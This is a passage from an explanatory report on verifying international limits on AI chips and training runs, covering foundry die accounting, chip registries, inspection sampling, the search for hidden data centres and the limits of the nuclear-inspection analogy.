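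The gap resembles the material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, but it should be much easier to close. Plutonium can stick to the inside of a pipe, whereas inspectors can count rejected dies one by one if the foundry keeps them. If 12,000 dies were missing, inspectors would find 180,000 rejects instead of 192,000.

A diverter could fill the gap with blank silicon or scrap from another product, so inspectors would also have to examine a sample of the rejects. One reject in 16 would then be false, and a random sample of 47 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false die. If inspectors tested 300 and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the rejects, or 1,920 dies, were false. If they tested 3,000 and found none, that upper limit would fall to about 192 dies.

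The test records provide a separate check. They give a result for every position on every wafer, so a diverter would have to falsify 12,000 results. Test times could expose the falsification, because a machine usually spends longer on a working die than on one that fails early. Memory suppliers could also help. If the missing dies were for H100s, they would need 60,000 stacks of HBM, and the three main producers know how many they have sold to each customer. A hidden stockpile of HBM would weaken this check.

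Some rejected dies may still be usable, however. Chip designers plan for defects, and an H100 uses only 132 of its 144 processing units. A die with too many faults for an H100 might still make a slower accelerator. Inspectors would therefore want to see the scrap destroyed after they had sampled it.

Inspectors would also have to confirm the number of wafers. The foundry's purchases of blank wafers and the logs of its lithography machines would help, since an undeclared batch has to pass through the same machines as the declared ones. Such an audit might add little at TSMC, which has a strong commercial reason to count its customers' dies correctly. It would be more valuable if rival governments had agreed to limit production and each suspected the other of exceeding the limit.

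### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union once had such an agreement for missiles, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The first stages of the two looked much alike. From July 1988 until the end of May 2001, up to 30 Americans monitored the exits day and night. They could stop any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 first stage, measure its load and, from 1990, X-ray a missile in its canister. A few times a year they could have a canister opened, but they had no right to walk around the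 workshops.

| | Missiles at Votkinsk | Large AI dies at a foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one item | About 16 m long and 37 tonnes for an SS-20 | About 8 cm² and 1.5 grams |
| Number leaving | Dozens a year | About 400,000 from 10,000 wafers |
| What inspectors looked for, or would have to | A banned type of missile | A permitted die going to a forbidden buyer |

The 12,000 dies in the example would weigh less than 20 kg and fit in a suitcase. Guards at the gate would have to search every employee and every bag, which no foundry would tolerate for long. Watching the exit is more realistic at a server factory, because 1,500 eight-chip servers weigh roughly 200 tonnes. But dies removed earlier might never reach that factory.

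The last row of the table shows a more basic difference. An SS-20 at the gate was a violation in itself, but an inspector who finds an H100 die leaving TSMC cannot tell whether the shipment is lawful until someone establishes who will receive it.

### Proposals for verifiable manufacturing

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip between its design and its manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage.

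Tampering and diversion are different problems, but they overlap. A location ping is worthless if someone at the factory has copied the chip's secret key or altered the circuit that signs the replies. Auditors would also need many of the same design files, test results and production logs to detect either problem.

Foundries guard those records because a competitor who learned TSMC's yield could estimate its costs, and because customers do not want rivals to see their designs. Ilhan and colleagues therefore suggest neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data without revealing secrets. A verifier might read the test records and tell governments only whether the counts of dies, rejects and shipments were consistent. Governments could then enter the shipped chips in a registry, as some treaty proposals suggest.

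The hope is that such methods could work even between geopolitical rivals, which would require China to admit verifiers to SMIC and Taiwan to admit them to TSMC. The approved factories in China show that companies will accept outside reviews in exchange for a reliable supply of tools. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so the United States would have to decide whether to offer it the same bargain.

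## Proposals to inspect declared data centres, 2023–2026

Since 2023 a small group of researchers has proposed agreements more ambitious than export controls, in which rival governments would limit how they train AI models and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. No state has accepted such an agreement, but the proposals are detailed enough to show what the inspectors would do and what they would probably miss.

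### The first designs and their successors

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed examining chips for evidence of the work they had done. (Chinchilla was a large language model.) During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights in memory. The chip's built-in software would interrupt the work at random moments to save a hash of those weights, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings, and would have to show which recorded run had produced any hash an inspector found. A large forbidden run would leave hashes on many chips, and inspectors would need to find one on only a single chip.

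Inspections of declared data centres work only if inspectors know which chips exist. Shavit proposes that a group of governments count chips at the factory and record each one's identification number and owner in a directory. Owners would report every resale and loss, and if chips disappeared on the way to a buyer, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them. He concedes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

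Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, borrowed more directly from nuclear inspection. States would declare the location, specifications and identification number of every cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and sites that destroy old chips, or in transit for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would itself be a violation, unlike under export controls.

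Later proposals mostly add to these two. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests giving states a reason to take part: only countries that met an international agency's standards could import the best chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares simple physical counts with technical methods that engineers have yet to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six layers of verification.

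Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, in one place or on a fast network, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that limit. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so unmonitored clusters would be too slow to be much use to anyone trying to evade the ban.

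| Proposal | What states or owners declare | What inspectors check | How they would find undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each AI chip and its owner, and records of training runs | Serial numbers, logs and signs of tampering on a random sample | Mainly by tracking chips from the factory, with visits to suspicious data centres |
| Baker | Each chip's location, type and number, and the machines that make chips | That listed chips are present and intact, that no others are on site, and that scrapped chips are really destroyed | Satellites, purchasing records, human sources and challenge inspections |
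| Scher and Thiergart | Chips and where they are | The number of chips in each data centre, with cameras to show whether any leave | Mainly by tracking the chip supply chain |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Where chips are and how their owners use them | Chips, monitoring equipment and possible hidden rooms | Visits to suspect sites, suppliers' documents, satellite and infrared images, news and social media |
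| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and training runs above 10²² operations | What the chips are doing, with inspectors on site at first | Intelligence, supply records, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections |

Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, probably could not sign such a treaty as a state. As a solution, the MIRI draft points to Taiwan's three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA, which lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

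### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a company has declared 100,000 H100s in one data centre, in 12,500 servers with eight chips each. The inspectors start with the registry, which should be drawn from the chips' makers and reported sales so that they can compare it with the company's declaration before they travel. If the registry lists 103,000 chips for this site, their first question is about the 3,000 the company did not declare.

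Inspectors would arrive at short notice, choose serial numbers at random and ask the staff to produce those chips. Shavit notes that makers often burn the number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both by eye and electronically. A match shows that the company has not sold that chip. The staff might claim that a missing chip left for another site the day before. To rule out this excuse, Baker would require data centres to keep every chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

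Inspectors would next test whether the chip works, because someone could have put a genuine-looking number on a dead board, like the replica servers in the Super Micro case. They could have the server switched on, ask the chip to sign a random number with its secret key, and give it a calculation that a weaker chip could not finish in time. In Shavit's scheme they would also copy the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. He accepts that an owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can probably defeat its security, but most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks it is enough that inspectors can tell when someone has broken into a chip, as they can with an IAEA seal, even if they can't prevent it.

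Other inspectors look for chips that are not on the list. They count the chips in the server halls, search rooms that are supposed to contain none, and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Another inspector has to watch the exits during the search, or staff could move a rack from an unsearched room into one the team has already searched.

Before leaving, the inspectors install cameras and seals so that they can rely on their count later. Seals are harder to use here than in a plutonium store, because people have to keep opening the equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Not all of them would require someone to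 open a server, but seals on individual servers would still not last. It would make more sense to seal unused doors and stored chips and point cameras at the exits of the halls.

Inspectors depend on the record of chip movements, which must show that a faulty chip sent for repair reached the repair shop and that its replacement came from somewhere on the registry. An owner could divert chips by falsely reporting that they had been scrapped. To prevent this, Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction or that owners be required to store old chips until they are too outdated to be worth stealing.

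Return visits should be random as well as frequent. If inspectors always came in January, a company could lend 20,000 chips to a secret project in February and have them back before the next inspection. Cameras should catch this, but a random visit in June would also catch it without relying on them.

### How many chips to check

The sampling rule for cans of plutonium works equally well for chips. This table gives the number of chips, out of 100,000, that inspectors would have to check at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing or fake.

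| Missing or fake chips | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 |
| 100 | about 2,280 |
| 10 | about 20,570 |

A loss of 1,000 chips is easy to detect. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so a team of three could make the 230 checks needed in about a month. To find ten missing chips, 21 inspectors would need most of a year. That would rarely be worthwhile, since ten H100s can't do much, but someone has to decide how many missing chips are too many. Nuclear inspectors use a threshold called the significant quantity. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would be a very strict equivalent. Inspectors would need about 12,670 checks to have the same chance of detecting a loss of 17 chips, one more than that limit.

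Inspectors should test one chip in each of 230 servers rather than all eight chips in each of 29 servers. A thief would probably take whole servers, so 1,000 missing chips would mean 125 missing servers. Testing only 29 servers would save time and cover slightly more than 230 chips, but inspectors would have only about a 25 per cent chance of choosing a server that was missing.

Shavit instead calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine to find some that took part in a forbidden training run. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations somewhere among 100,000 H100s, they would need to examine 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the evidence within 30 days of the end of the run. For the whole world, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year.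 This would take about 232 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Those numbers are encouraging, but as with the cans of plutonium, they hold only if the list is complete. If the company has another 5,000 chips in an unmarked building, inspectors can't find them by sampling the declared ones. Better sampling may even give a cheat more reason to keep chips off the list from the start.

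### The search for hidden data centres

Looking for undeclared chips is a separate job from inspecting declared sites, and most of it happens far from them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and judges this search the part most likely to fail, mainly because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

Power use is an obvious clue to a hidden data centre, because about 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could search its records for such customers if its government allowed it to. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also use power steadily. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Ansari found no published figures on how often such a search would raise a false alarm. A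 state hiding a data centre could also build its own generators.

Nearly all the power a data centre uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment may be visible from space. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only about 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so one on a building of that size would be unusual. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled unit found on a supermarket or hospital. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

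Purchases can reveal a data centre that satellites would miss. Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, backup generators, network switches and a lot of cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to look for customers with no declared site. This resembles the IAEA's analysis of nuclear trade.

Intelligence agencies would probably have to supply many of the leads on undeclared data centres. Baker reviewed the four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. He concludes that intelligence tips were the main or only reason the agency began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council. He found no case in which the agency's ordinary procedures had provided the first lead. An AI inspectorate would have less experience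 than the IAEA and would be looking for buildings that are much more common than reactors.

Whistleblowers may be more useful than they were in the nuclear case. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do advanced AI research, so inspectors could interview a sizeable share of them. Anyone who had left a well-known laboratory and could not explain where they now worked would merit further questioning. However, a small site employs few people who could report it, and a state can threaten their families.

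### How large a data centre could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to hide them. The figure comes from a single study, in which a program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

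Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They suggest a rough ceiling of about a million chips for the largest possible hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million.

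That ceiling offers limited reassurance, because a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Epoch AI has located data centres housing only about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million chips. A government that wanted a secret data centre might well take the chips from a company whose purchases are on record and report them as scrapped or in storage.

Even one of the smaller hidden sites, with 10,000 H100s, would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for a training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten months. Enforcing the 10²⁴ limit would therefore require finding sites that satellites probably cannot detect. A ban only on runs above 10²⁶ operations would have a better chance of being enforced.

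Teague and colleagues found that a state hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed could power and cool them, but would have great trouble repairing them. They consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely.

### Where to begin

Scher and Thiergart believe inspectors could start counting chips immediately, since this requires only access to the buildings, a list and some cameras. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can now share one training run over a network. Most of the other methods in their report still need years of research.

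*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and others, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, which draw on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. A state that had secretly broken the security of its chips would still have to fool the monitoring devices and keep its staff quiet. But building all six layers would take more time and money, and they may be less independent than they look if the same government controls the building, the power supply and the staff.

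*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford, favours putting verification hardware inside data centres. Devices that both sides trusted could measure the chips' power use and network traffic and give inspectors a continuous record between visits. That trust would be difficult to establish, because the host would suspect that the device was being used to spy and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it.

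The MIRI draft would move chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. It is the only one of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten that requires this. Inspectors could watch a few large sites much more closely than thousands of small ones, and a government could switch off a whole site if it lost confidence in it. However, owners could no longer choose where to keep their equipment, and the sites would be attractive targets in a war.

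Under the draft, a council consisting at first of the United States and China would approve challenge inspections, and it can take active decisions only if all its members agree. Read on its own, the article that sets this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters majority.

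The four approaches overlap, and seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart's proposal is the best place to start. A count made now would be useful even if the technology came later, because nobody can go back and count the chips a country had in 2026. Inspectors in Iran faced this problem with centrifuge rotors. The objection is that governments might stop at counting because it is the cheapest part and looks impressive.

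### Objections to the nuclear comparison

In 2023, after OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for AI, the non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the agency might not be the best model. Baker and Belfield defend the comparison, though Baker does so on the condition that researchers first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips. Some of the strongest objections are limits that supporters admit in their own proposals.

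Uranium leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can find years later, but chips leave no such trace once removed. Defenders of data-centre inspections reply that a large data centre is hard to hide and that chips, unlike nuclear material in powder form, have serial numbers. Inspectors would find it easier to account for chips than for plutonium, but if they arrived at an empty hall, they would have much less chance of proving what had been there.

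Belfield's best argument is that AI chip production is concentrated in few companies. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59. He also expects that governments could concentrate on five to ten very large AI developers. Baker adds that the world had perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres, compared with about 700 facilities under IAEA safeguards. The comparison becomes less favourable if inspections also cover smaller data centres. The world may have 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and a threshold of 16 H100s would also include university departments and small firms.

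Inspectors can record new chips at the factory, but they would also have to find millions of existing ones among thousands of owners. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips will still matter even if new chips soon outnumber them, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's supply. They also would not rely on owners to come forward, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. The NPT's inspectors also started with a state's own report of its existing material, but the nuclear industry of 1970 was much smaller and mostly under government control.

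A ten-year-old AI chip is nearly worthless, whereas plutonium made in 1970 still works in a bomb. Shavit hopes that the chips' obsolescence will gradually solve the problem of the existing stock. But AI researchers also keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer calculations. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 370, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites. The IAEA has kept its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg since the 1970s, but an AI inspectorate might have to lower its equivalent every year.

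The MIRI draft would slow the development of better algorithms by restricting research into them, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea". Someone would then need to check which ideas scientists were working on, a problem that nuclear inspectors mostly don't have.

Remote use is probably the most serious difference, because a customer can log in to rented chips on another continent, and nobody can enrich uranium that way. Supporters of inspection say that inspectors could use Shavit's logs to see what a chip had worked on, and could rerun part of a declared job to check whether they got the same result. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside, so that it could be used to answer users' questions but would not be useful in a large training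 run. An inspector could check much of this by following the cables.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Other researchers have estimated that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Programs that recognise AI training from its power use and network traffic were right 95 per cent of the time in tests, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to disguise the work. If a forbidden training run succeeded, the owner could copy the finished model to another country in minutes, and returning the chips to the declared site would then achieve little.

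Companies will also resist inspection because they have secrets to protect. Baker argues that a list of data centres should be acceptable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Shavit would let owners remove the storage drives from sensitive servers and take the servers to a neutral site for inspection. Both sides would check the training records on a computer that neither could copy from. But a valuable AI model, unlike a centrifuge plant, can be copied onto a few storage drives and stolen. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to remove drives or data, but it would require owners to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. That is much more access than the few short visits a year to cascade halls that centrifuge operators hesitated over for years.
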